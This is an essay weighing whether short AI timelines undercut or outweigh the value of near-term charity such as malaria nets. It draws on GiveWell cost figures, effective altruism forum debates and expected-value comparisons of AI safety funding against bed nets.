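# Does a short AI timeline make near-term charity worthless? The argument and its answers

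## What the argument is about and where it came from

A donor had planned to give $10,000 for insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which protect families in poor countries from malaria. But she also expects that within ten years somebody will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such AI might rid the world of malaria without her help, or it might kill everyone, including the people the nets protect. She wants to know whether she should still pay for nets or do something else with the money.

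Donors, charity workers and philosophers have argued over versions of this question since about 2010. Most of them belong to, or are close to, effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where a given amount of money or effort does the most good.

Their forecasts are mostly about transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could upend the world economy without being superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at nearly everything. Many people in the debate instead talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can, and they often use the terms loosely. The AI transition is the period from the arrival of transformative AI until its effects have spread through the world.

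In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives. For example, someone might put 20% on the next three years and 40% on the seven after that, and spread the rest over the following century. That person, like the donor with the $10,000, has a short timeline, because most of the probability falls within about ten years.

Near-term charity is giving meant to help people or animals alive now or soon, such as donations for malaria nets, cash transfers to very poor households, or campaigns to get hens out of cages. AI work is giving meant to make the AI transition go well, including donations for safety research, policy and preparation.

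Most people in this debate compare the two by expected value: they multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic will certainly save two lives, while a vaccine project of the same cost has one chance in a hundred of saving 500 and will otherwise save nobody. The clinic's expected value is 2 lives and the project's is 0.01 × 500 = 5. A donor who goes by expected value alone funds the vaccine project, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

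### What near-term charity buys

Near-term charity is usually measured against the work of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the programs that save or improve lives at the lowest cost and directs donors' money to them. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries. It expects those programs to save about 86,000 lives. That estimate includes only grants mainly intended to prevent deaths, so dividing $427 million by 86,000 does not give the cost of saving a life.

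GiveWell (2021) explains its estimates of the cost of saving a life in a guide last updated in November 2025. The guide averages the cost across grants from 2022 to 2024 and rounds it up to the nearest $500.

| Program | Cost of delivering it | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
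| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

At these prices, $10,000 delivers nearly 1,700 nets and saves about 1.8 lives. *Closing the malaria gap* (2026), from the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that supplies the nets, gives a figure of $2 per net, but that covers only the net itself, while GiveWell's $6 includes delivery to a household. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for nets "exceptionally strong", based on many high-quality studies.

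A net costs six dollars, but saving a life with nets costs thousands, because most nets do not prevent a death. GiveWell (2021) estimated the effect of one grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in Guinea, where $4,500 paid for about 1,001 nets at 2020 prices. Households used about 79% of them, or 795, and each covered 1.8 people on average, so the nets protected 1,431 people. At Guinea's death rates, about twelve of those people would have died each year, of any cause, without the nets. Based on studies of nets, GiveWell estimated that the nets would reduce this to about 11.4. A net protects for 2.1 years on average, so averting 0.6 deaths per year meant averting 1.3 in total. GiveWell then subtracted nearly a quarter, because a donation for nets leads other funders to move some of their own money elsewhere, which left about one life saved.

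The calculation leaves out nonfatal malaria and the possibility that children who escape malaria earn more as adults. The lives it counts are saved within a few years of the gift, because the nets give a little over two years of protection.

A donor can't assume the next donation will match these figures. Costs vary by place. In March 2024, for example, GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and about $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell funds the best opportunities first, so it expects later donations to achieve somewhat less, and it describes its estimates as often highly uncertain. Still, a donor can check each step of an estimate against surveys and trials, and challenge any step. Nobody has a comparable step-by-step estimate for AI work, and this was already contentious when the dispute began.

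### The first round, 2010–2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. In late 2010 it ran a fundraising drive in which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the software executive Edwin Evans matched gifts up to a total of $125,000 until 20 January 2011. The appeal, Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), was aimed at people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent", applying expected value to the whole future. Tallinn gave because he thought machines would replace humans as the most intelligent species this century, and that humanity would have only one chance to get the handover right.

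Readers of the forum LessWrong responded with donations, including one of $13,200 and one of $2,700, which was the whole balance of the donor's bank account. In the discussion below Anissimov's appeal, one commenter pointed out that anyone who judges acts by their consequences and gives the Institute $10,000 must already believe that the gift does significantly more good than saving the life of a child in the developing world. The donor with the $10,000 faces the same comparison, though at current prices her money could save nearly two children.

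GiveWell had looked at the Institute earlier that year. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post written that June ahead of the Institute's annual conference, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor, but he planned to attend the conference and said he was open to changing his mind.

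The main argument took place in the comments, where a reader, Paul Crowley, told Karnofsky that for anyone who cares about total wellbeing, even the most efficient charity for people alive today could hardly match one that slightly reduced existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers. Karnofsky agreed with the statement, taken literally, but denied that charities working on existential risk are therefore the best ones to support. He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any of them improved the odds of survival by a non-negligible amount. It also bothered him that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. He thought projects with visible results in the short or medium term have their mistakes corrected by real results more often, and so succeed more often.

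Karnofsky compared his position to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that the victim seems obliged to pay even if there is only a minute chance the stranger is honest. Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the numbers, but here he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low.

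Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied with a calculation. A single vote in an American swing state has about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting a mugging. With about seven billion people then alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. One chance in ten million of achieving that cut would lower the risk by one in a billion, and he found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do as much. His figures work out to seven lives saved in expectation, which would cost $38,500 with nets at GiveWell's current estimate. So the calculation does not by itself favor AI over nets, at least for a donor who can give more than that over a lifetime and doesn't count future generations. Beckstead meant it only to show that a gift with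 such long odds need not be a mugging.

In January 2012, Karnofsky wrote that he still stood by all the points in his post. In 2014, he was debating how far to trust unusual forecasts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Institute's founders.

### The worry spreads, 2022–2026

For most of the following decade, people who worked on AI and people who worked on malaria kept to their own work. In August 2022, the pseudonymous user freedomandutility asked on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, whether everyone outside AI was disregarding the forecasts (*Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*). The post gave examples of decisions that ought to depend on them, such as whether to donate now or later. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally, answered that AGI timelines made no difference to the day-to-day job of making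 net distributions more efficient and transparent, though the foundation did closely follow vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides. The employee added that AGI would surely affect net distributions once it arrived, but that until then the right thing was to keep helping as many people as possible.

Others tried to include AI timelines in their calculations. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* modeled how a funder should divide money between programs that produce benefits quickly and those that produce them slowly. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* objected that GiveWell didn't discount benefits many years away heavily enough.

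By 2025, people with no interest in modeling were also discussing the question. Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, argued bluntly that anyone who expects superintelligence should also expect it to deal with poverty, pandemics and animal suffering, provided it shares human values, so the money should go toward making sure that it does. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, from January of that year, was more moderate. It did not call for everyone to move to AI, but it asked whether current health and animal projects would hold up in a world transformed by AI. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), one of the movement's founders, reported in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that the rise of AI safety would leave behind, while others wanted it to return to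 global health and animal welfare.

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), a funder of alternatives to meat, saw at least an even chance of transformative AI within one to six years. Conrad thought that colleagues outside AI were not acting as though they believed this, and compared them to health and climate funders who had not planned for a second Trump presidency when the odds were about even, and then saw USAID dismantled. Conrad wrote the post quickly and was about 70% confident in its thesis.

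Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of both AI work and global health, made much the same admission about itself. In June 2026 it invited proposals on global health in a world transformed by AI, and Mousa (2026) announced the call on the forum in *Coefficient Giving RFP*. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* said that the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and growth did not account for the possibility of such a world. The funder set aside $10–30 million to begin correcting this.

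A month later the same funder raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its main reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years and wanted to spend some of its own early. AI was a secondary reason to spend early. If humanity comes through the transition to advanced AI safely, the world may be so much richer that the poor need less charity, so a fixed budget for global health does more good when the funder spends it sooner. On 30 November Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further $3.5 billion for largely the same reasons, $2 billion of it for malaria. Short timelines have not stopped this funder from paying for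 malaria nets, although it is also expanding its AI work rapidly. In October the Against Malaria Foundation announced, in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), that the funder had pledged it a share of the proceeds from investments in AI.

### Four positions and where they part

There are four common answers to the question facing the donor with $10,000. The undercutting view is that AI destroys the value of other charitable work, because superintelligence will soon either solve the problems charities work on or kill the people they help. The outweighing view is that nets do as much good as ever, but AI work does more per dollar. Defenders of near-term charity hold that it keeps its value and remains a good use of her money, because people will keep dying of cheaply preventable causes until the AI transition reaches them. Advocates of saving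 would have her invest the money and give it away during or after the transition, when she will know more about what the world needs and may have more to give.

They disagree on three points. The first is how soon the transition will come. Published forecasts range from a couple of years to the next century. The second is how fast its benefits will reach the poorest people, since a cure in a California laboratory doesn't help a child in Guinea until someone has approved it, paid for it and delivered it. The third is whether a donor may act on a forecast that most people reject. Her neighbors and most governments and health ministries are not planning for superintelligence within ten years, and she has to decide how much their disbelief should count against her own reasoning.

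## The case that AI makes other charity nearly worthless

The undercutting view is the most radical of the four. It implies that spending $10,000 on malaria nets is close to worthless, even though the nets would save the lives of nearly two children.

People reach this conclusion from three predictions. AI may solve the problems charities work on, kill the people charities help, or change the world so much that plans made today stop making sense.

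### Three predictions about AI

Albert relies on the optimistic prediction, which is about aligned AI (AI with goals that humans would endorse). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this prediction when he asked Lewis Bollard, who funds work on farm animals, whether he was trying to make conditions more tolerable "until AI solves this problem for us". Bollard replied that even if AI invents excellent substitutes for meat, they will still face cultural and political barriers. Seth Ariel Green, who researches ways to end factory farming, recounts the exchange in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*.

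Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, thinks replies like Bollard's underestimate general intelligence. Animal advocates often expect AI to make cheap cultivated meat possible, but lobbyists to keep it off the shelves. Dickens sees no reason to assume that the politics of 2026 would delay it, because AGI could do the work of chemists, campaigners and policy experts. By the same reasoning, an AI might design a better malaria vaccine, run the factories, plan the deliveries and persuade the health ministries.

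He borrows an illustration of the speed from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who imagines trillions of AIs thinking and acting a hundred times faster than people. Kokotajlo compares living alongside them to being a typical person in England who experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that the five centuries from 1520 to 2020 seem to last five years. Railways appear in January of the fourth year, and the Wright brothers fly that November. At that speed, a charity's ten-year plan would have to stay useful through a thousand years' worth of change.

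The pessimistic prediction is that superintelligence will be misaligned, with goals that conflict with human survival. Dickens expects such an AI to wipe out all life on Earth. If that happens in nine years, a two-year-old saved by a bed net today will die at eleven, and the donor will have given the child nine more years instead of the full life she expected to give.

A third group takes no position on whether AI will be good or bad. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035. For example, McDonald's might not honor a pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens in an economy where human labor is worth nothing, and the company, eggs or cages might not exist by then. So they advise advocates to count a project's effects after the change as worth about zero, unless there is a specific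 reason to think those effects will last. One estimate of the work of Anima International, an animal charity, in Poland assumed that corporate pledges stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When Lizka and West tried a schedule that allows for AI, the median fell to nine. They call the schedule oversimplified, and their review took about two days, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should make some adjustment of this kind.

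The case is strongest when the three predictions are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that within fifteen years there is a 50% chance that AI ends malaria, a 20% chance that it kills everyone, and a 20% chance that it makes today's health programs irrelevant in some other way. That leaves a 10% chance that a program begun now still matters after fifteen years. The donor can conclude that the program's long-term benefits will probably be lost without knowing which prediction is right.

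### The argument step by step

The optimistic and pessimistic predictions also form a dilemma, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They want people to prepare for many problems that advanced AI could bring, such as seizures of power and races for resources in space, and they imagine a sceptic's reply. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, the sceptic says, it will take over and none of those problems will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. Either way, alignment is the only thing anyone needs to work on now.

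The sceptic is talking about problems that AI creates, but the same reasoning applies just as easily to malaria. Written out, it looks like this:

1. How good the future is depends almost entirely on how the AI transition goes.
2. So an action has almost no value unless it improves the transition.
3. Direct AI work, such as safety research and AI policy, is the only thing that improves the transition.
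4. So all other charity is nearly worthless.

Each premise has some plausibility. Premise 1 is plausible to anyone who expects superintelligence, and many people accept it but reject the conclusion. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 requires "the future" to include next year, which is easy to overlook.

### Are there only two outcomes?

A dilemma fails if there is a third possibility, and the most obvious one here is that transformative AI doesn't come soon. Dickens allows that AI progress could reach a natural limit or that governments could halt it. In the comments on his post, he agreed that if timelines are long, or AGI is too unpredictable to plan for, animal advocates should carry on with traditional campaigns. Even people with short timelines usually give some probability to a long one. Someone who puts 20% on transformative AI arriving in the next three years and 40% on the seven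 after that still puts 40% on a decade without it, and in that decade ordinary charity works as it does now.

AI might also obey its owners and do little for the poor. John Huang, a commenter on Albert's post, thought that AI might simply extend the power of states and corporations, in which case it would solve moral problems only if they wanted it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people who want power could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. They would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the new wealth could go to only a few people. In such a world, the child in Guinea survives the arrival of AI but still lives in a village with malaria.

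The possibilities for animals are even more varied. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists cheap cultivated meat and extinction among them, but also larger and more intensive factory farming.

Dickens would say that many of these pictures are too tame, because he finds it implausible that transformative AI could arrive and leave today's laws, companies and lobbies in place. Even if AI stopped at the level of a very clever human, he thinks, nearly everyone would be out of work. This is a good objection to anyone who expects 2040 to look like 2026 with better laboratories. But an unrecognizable world could still be bad for the poor. Dickens also says that nobody can predict the strategies AGI would come up with, which makes it hard to see how a donor can be confident that the future will contain no malaria.

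A defender of undercutting can adopt Lizka and West's position that the donor shouldn't count on anything she does today mattering after the transition. This is probably the best version of the view, because it covers nearly every outcome without requiring anyone to predict which will happen. But it excludes only the benefits that come after the transition, and the donor's nets will have worn out by then.

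### Deaths before the transition

Premise 2 fails because, even if AI ends malaria in year ten, children will still die of it in years one to nine, and nets can prevent some of those deaths. A child who would have died in year two without a net is alive when the cure arrives.

A commenter on Albert's post, tobycrisford, made the same point: even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and eradicate all disease, many children would die of malaria in the meantime. Albert agreed that malaria donations would be worth making if everyone knew that AGI was close and would end disease, but replied that nobody knows whether AI will be aligned, so perhaps the money should go to alignment instead. Albert had first asked why anyone would work on problems that AI will solve, so this was a different argument, about which of two useful causes to fund.

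Green argues the same way about farm animals. He thinks both utopia and doom are very unlikely, and expects regulators to restrict AI after a few accidents. But even if he is wrong, and by 2035 either everyone will be dead or cultivated meat will be free and unlimited, he would keep working to end factory farming, because the suffering is so bad that stopping it even a day sooner is good.

The pessimistic prediction reduces the value of nets more, because extinction would cut short the lives they save. The reduction depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a child saved now would live another 60 years if AI doesn't kill everyone and nine if it does. With a 10% chance of extinction, saving her adds about 55 years in expectation (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 9). With a 50% chance it adds about 35, and with a 90% chance about 14, which is still almost a quarter of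 the full 60.

The figure may also need to be revised upward. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in the Taipei Times (2024) that AI makes some charity more valuable. Over several decades it might bring new medicines that let people live ten years longer. A child who escapes lead poisoning or malnutrition today would then have more years, and better ones, in which to benefit. Cowen thinks this raises the return on preventing childhood harms that are hard to reverse. Death is irreversible, so his reasoning should apply to nets too. Suppose the saved child would live another 70 years, instead of 60, if AI doesn't kill her. On these invented figures, her expected years fall below the original 60 only if the chance of extinction exceeds about 16%.

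Cowen thinks problems that can wait become less important. If fixing something costs $10 billion today and AI will bring the price down to $5 billion in ten years, there is less reason to fix it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar case. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, paying people to search for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until the AI arrives, after which it will do far more than they did. This undercutting is real, so a donor choosing between malaria nets and an early search for a malaria drug has good reason to let her AI timeline influence the choice.

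### AI could make AI work obsolete too

If a superintelligence can be trusted to cure malaria, it can presumably also write better AI policy than any think tank and do better safety research than any human. So expecting AI to solve our problems is also a reason against paying humans to work on AI policy and safety. Albert comes close to saying this in the post, which calls for more alignment funding. Albert doesn't believe that human labor can solve alignment anytime soon, and hopes that automated AI researchers will. If that is right, AI may soon make much of today's human alignment research obsolete, along with human-run drug discovery.

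The natural reply is that people have to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, or at least before they hand the problem to AI, because an AI that is already misaligned won't help. This is a good reply, but it depends on alignment having a deadline, and many other problems have deadlines too. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their answer to the sceptic on this. They would put off work on a problem if superintelligence can handle it later, and start now if the harm will come first or if the chance to prevent it will disappear. They apply this test to governance, but it also works for malaria, since a child who will die in the next rainy season can't wait for superintelligence.

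The prediction that plans will become obsolete counts equally against AI work. Lizka and West are skeptical of most projects that try to help animals by shaping advanced AI. An advocate might persuade a company to train its current models to care about animals, but the company could later change its training methods or drop the rule to please customers. Efficiency and competition might also determine how animals fare, whatever values the AI has. Dickens says that AI literacy workshops for charities will be useful only for a time, because smarter AI is easier to use and will eventually do the work itself.

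Even if a malaria program won't matter in 2040, it doesn't follow that a safety grant will, so premise 3 needs its own evidence. A commenter called simon told Albert that he didn't believe his next dollar or hour would have any expected effect on AGI, while he could spend either productively on global health. Albert called this fair and had no good answer for what the average donor could do, but did suggest moving into AI policy as a career. West, commenting on Green's post, thought Green underestimated how much AI would change, but agreed that projects designed for short timelines are often more speculative. A project that does good only if timelines are long can still have the higher expected value, even after a discount for the chance that they are short.

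### The bomb and the bridges

People have faced a version of this argument before. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled sitting in a New York restaurant after helping to build the atomic bomb. He looked out at the buildings and worked out how far the damage from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy, because he expected everything they built to be destroyed. Thirty years later, he said he had been wrong and was glad that the builders had gone ahead.

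A commenter on freedomandutility's 2022 post imagined an effective altruism movement founded in 1950. The commenter thought people worried about nuclear war would have dominated it for forty years, with doubtful results, while research on other causes suffered. Working on poverty would have seemed pointless if a nuclear winter was likely to make it irrelevant.

If the war had come, nobody would have been around to give Feynman's 1975 talk, so his joke about it is weak evidence of how large the danger was. But the case for the bridge doesn't depend on the danger being small. Suppose that each year there was a 2% chance of a war that would destroy it. On average, the bridge would still carry traffic for about 22 of its first 30 years, so a builder who took the risk seriously would have had good reason to build.

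Defenders of undercutting can point to two differences between AI and nuclear weapons. First, AI might cure malaria or build bridges, which nobody expected of nuclear weapons, so even a good outcome would reduce the need for charity. Second, many defenders expect the transition within ten years, much sooner than a 2% yearly risk would suggest. Both differences matter far more for a bridge, or for a drug that takes fifteen years to develop, than for a bed net that lasts two years.

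### Other work can improve the transition

Even if only the AI transition mattered, people other than AI researchers and lobbyists might be able to improve it. MacAskill argued in 2025 that effective altruists should take on the whole task of making the transition go well, which he said goes far beyond traditional AI safety.

Biosecurity is the easiest example. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that advanced AI could help reckless groups build engineered bioweapons and use them for blackmail. Better disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment would reduce this threat, whether or not their funders have ever thought about AI. A government that can respond quickly to a pandemic may also cope better with an AI emergency.

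Work on laws and institutions can matter in the same way, and some of it has to come early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the United States and China agreeing that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. They would have to sign before either one wins, because the winner would have no reason to agree.

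Moral persuasion is a less certain case. If the values people hold during the transition become hard to change afterward, the number of people who care about animals could matter a great deal. But Lizka and West warn that giving AI seemingly animal-friendly values could backfire, and they want a concrete reason to expect good effects before anyone funds such projects.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that as societies grow richer they tend to invest more in safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic. It seems like a stretch to argue from this that cash transfers and malaria nets also help the transition. A net in Guinea has almost no effect on what an AI company does in California within ten years, and a donor who buys one should do so because it might save a child. The objection to premise 3 therefore supports giving to biosecurity and some political work, while the case for nets depends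 on the objection to premise 2.

### A milder claim

A more moderate position is that AI removes perhaps 50–90% of other charity's value, rather than all of it. This view avoids most of these problems. Someone who holds it can admit that AI might come late, that it might not help the poor, and that early benefits count, and still say that donors should move a lot of money.

This is a reasonable position, but the range is too wide for a donor to act on. Suppose a project used to do three times as much good per dollar as the best alternative. If AI removes half its value, it is still one and a half times as good, and the donor should keep funding it. If AI removes 90%, it is less than a third as good, and she should switch to the alternative.

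The main problem is that no single percentage fits all charities. Lizka and West suggest that even a simple discount of 10% a year would be better than ignoring AI. At that rate, a benefit one year away loses 10% of its value, and a benefit 30 years away loses about 96%. Only benefits that arrive between about seven and 22 years from now lose 50–90%. A long campaign to change farming laws might fall in that range, but the range greatly overstates the loss for bed nets.

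AI makes some projects more valuable. If it teaches more people how to make a dangerous pathogen, controls on the materials they would need protect more lives. Preventing permanent brain damage in children does more good if AI makes the world they grow up in much richer. Such projects may be a minority, and it would be suspicious if every charity concluded that AI had made its own work more important. But a donor who applied the same discount to every project would cut these along with the ones that deserve it.

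So donors and charities have to review their plans. A charity that expects its benefits in 2045 should be able to explain why they will survive the transition, or how it could deliver some of them sooner. If it can't, a donor with a short timeline has good reason to give elsewhere. The donor with $10,000 can ask the same question of the people who distribute nets, who can answer it easily because most of the children they save would have died within the next two or three years.

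## The case that AI work does more good per dollar

On the outweighing view, malaria nets are still worth buying, but the donor's $10,000 does more good if it pays for AI work. This is a stronger reason to move money than undercutting, because showing that nets still save lives doesn't refute it.

Some people who favor AI work have made this point in response to rebuttals of the undercutting view. They also worry that charity workers ask whether their work has become useless when they should ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere. A worker can usually answer no to the first question and carry on. It would also be surprising if someone who came to expect transformative AI within ten years kept exactly the same priorities.

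Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a couple in Boston, had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%. Kaufman explained in May 2026 that very powerful AI was coming quickly and that they wanted to help prevent a disaster while they still could. Lately they have put political donations first. Kaufman left a big technology company in 2022 and now works at a nonprofit, building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He earns much less there, so 81% of their income is less money than half of it used to be.

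They can afford it. Stock returns on their retirement savings raised their net worth by 18% after inflation in a year when they gave away most of what they earned. Kaufman thinks more savings would improve their lives only if the world stays fairly normal. He considers that less and less likely, so he now wants to stop paying into their retirement accounts as well. He puts the odds that the world will have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%, mainly because of AI. Their giving is good evidence that they believe their own forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the money does more good than nets would have done.

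### Counting only people now alive

The simplest comparison counts only people alive today. Suppose that transformative AI comes within ten years and might kill everyone. Suppose also, for illustration, that $1 billion of AI work lowers that risk by 0.01 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.99%. With about eight billion people alive, the money saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Nets cost $5,500 per life saved. On these numbers, the donor's $10,000 saves eight lives in expectation through AI work and 1.8 through nets.

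If nets save one life per $5,500, $1 billion spent on them would save about 182,000 people, or 0.0023% of everyone alive. AI work would save as many people on average if $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0023 percentage points, which is less than a quarter of the reduction assumed in the illustration.

A donor who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to fund AI work if her timeline is short. If the danger is sixty years away, many of those people will have died of something else by then, so preventing extinction will save fewer of them.

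The comparison also depends on whether she counts lives or years of life. Nets mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive has perhaps 40 years left. Saving a year of life costs about $31 through the AI work in the illustration and about $92 through nets, so counting years shrinks the advantage of AI work from 4.4 times to about three times.

### Nobody knows the size of the cut

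The cost per life depends on how far $1 billion lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the EA Forum, collects some rough estimates, including one from a proposed fund that would aim to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. That is $125 to $1,250 per life. The illustration uses the cautious end of this range, but the range is based on the fund's target.

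Another estimate in the post starts from an old guess by the careers organization 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The post assumes thirty years of spending and an initial risk of 10%, so $3 billion would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or $375 per life saved. It was unclear whether the 1% meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. The post uses the first reading, and saving a life would cost a tenth as much under the second.

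Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) gives a far less favorable answer. Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction from all causes this century, and a project that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. He estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, about a hundred times the cost with nets. He thought his assumptions were somewhat conservative, and even at that cost he called the project a good buy compared with extra health spending in rich countries.

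| Estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, from his main assumptions | 0.00013 | about $100,000 |
| Break-even with nets | 0.0023 | $5,500 |
| The illustration | 0.01 | $1,250 |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, for AI | 0.033 | $375 |

The largest cut in the table is about 250 times the smallest, and the break-even point lies between them.

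Breaking the estimate into steps doesn't help much, because each step needs its own guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of AGI in our lifetime, a 5% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose also that $500 million solves 1% of the problem. The money would then cut the risk of extinction by 0.004 percentage points, equivalent to saving 320,000 lives at about $1,560 each. But if it solves only 0.1% of the problem, each life costs $15,600, nearly three times as much as with nets. No trial or survey can show which figure is closer. A commenter on Lewis's post had worked on a model in which saving a year of life cost about £2, and admitted that its cost of lowering the risk was "just pulled from the air".

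Some professionals do make such estimates. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses them to compare projects, according to an answer in *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*. In the same discussion, the grantmaker Claire Zabel said the estimates go out of date quickly because a line of research can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party might become far less useful after an election. By contrast, she said, one study that GiveWell relies on took eight years to complete, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

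AI work might well do more good per dollar for people alive today. But a fourfold advantage in a calculation this rough is a weak reason to give up a well-tested way of saving children, unless the donor has special knowledge of the project she would fund.

### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. The best-known attempt to count them is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilization could support 10¹⁰ people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at once. He estimated that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling these stars. He got far larger numbers by including simulated minds.

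Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of space settlement by more than decades. Lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who cite Bostrom's paper now usually use the term to mean the loss from extinction.

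If the donor counts these people, cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points for $1 billion saves an expected 10¹⁹ lives, or ten billion per dollar. Spending $1 billion on AI work would match bed nets if it had only about two chances in a billion billion of preventing extinction. Even Lewis's estimate is far higher than that.

Even if she rejects space settlement, she can still get a much larger estimate of the lives at stake. Suppose she expects ten more generations of eight billion people on Earth and values them equally with people alive now. The number of lives lost to extinction is then eleven times as large, and the cost per life saved in the illustration falls from $1,250 to about $114. Under Lewis's assumptions, saving a life would still cost about $9,000, so nets would remain the better buy. With a hundred more generations instead of ten, that $9,000 would fall to about $1,000.

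### Reasons to reject the larger sum

Many people don't think that a person who never exists has lost anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of their descendants doesn't make it worse. Bostrom accepted that on this view, if nobody now alive would benefit from settling space, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. For a donor who holds this view, the comparison is again between $1,250 and $5,500.

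She may also have to worry about delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a superintelligence that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People could then expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. For people alive now, launching it immediately would be better than never launching it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Waiting while researchers make it safer can be worthwhile, usually for no more than a few years, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

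If superintelligence would have saved those people, a five-day delay results in 850,000 deaths, slightly more than the number of lives the $1 billion in the illustration saves. So a donor who counts only existing people and expects AI to end aging should want her money to make AI safer without delaying it much. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper, and anyone who includes them has much more reason to wait.

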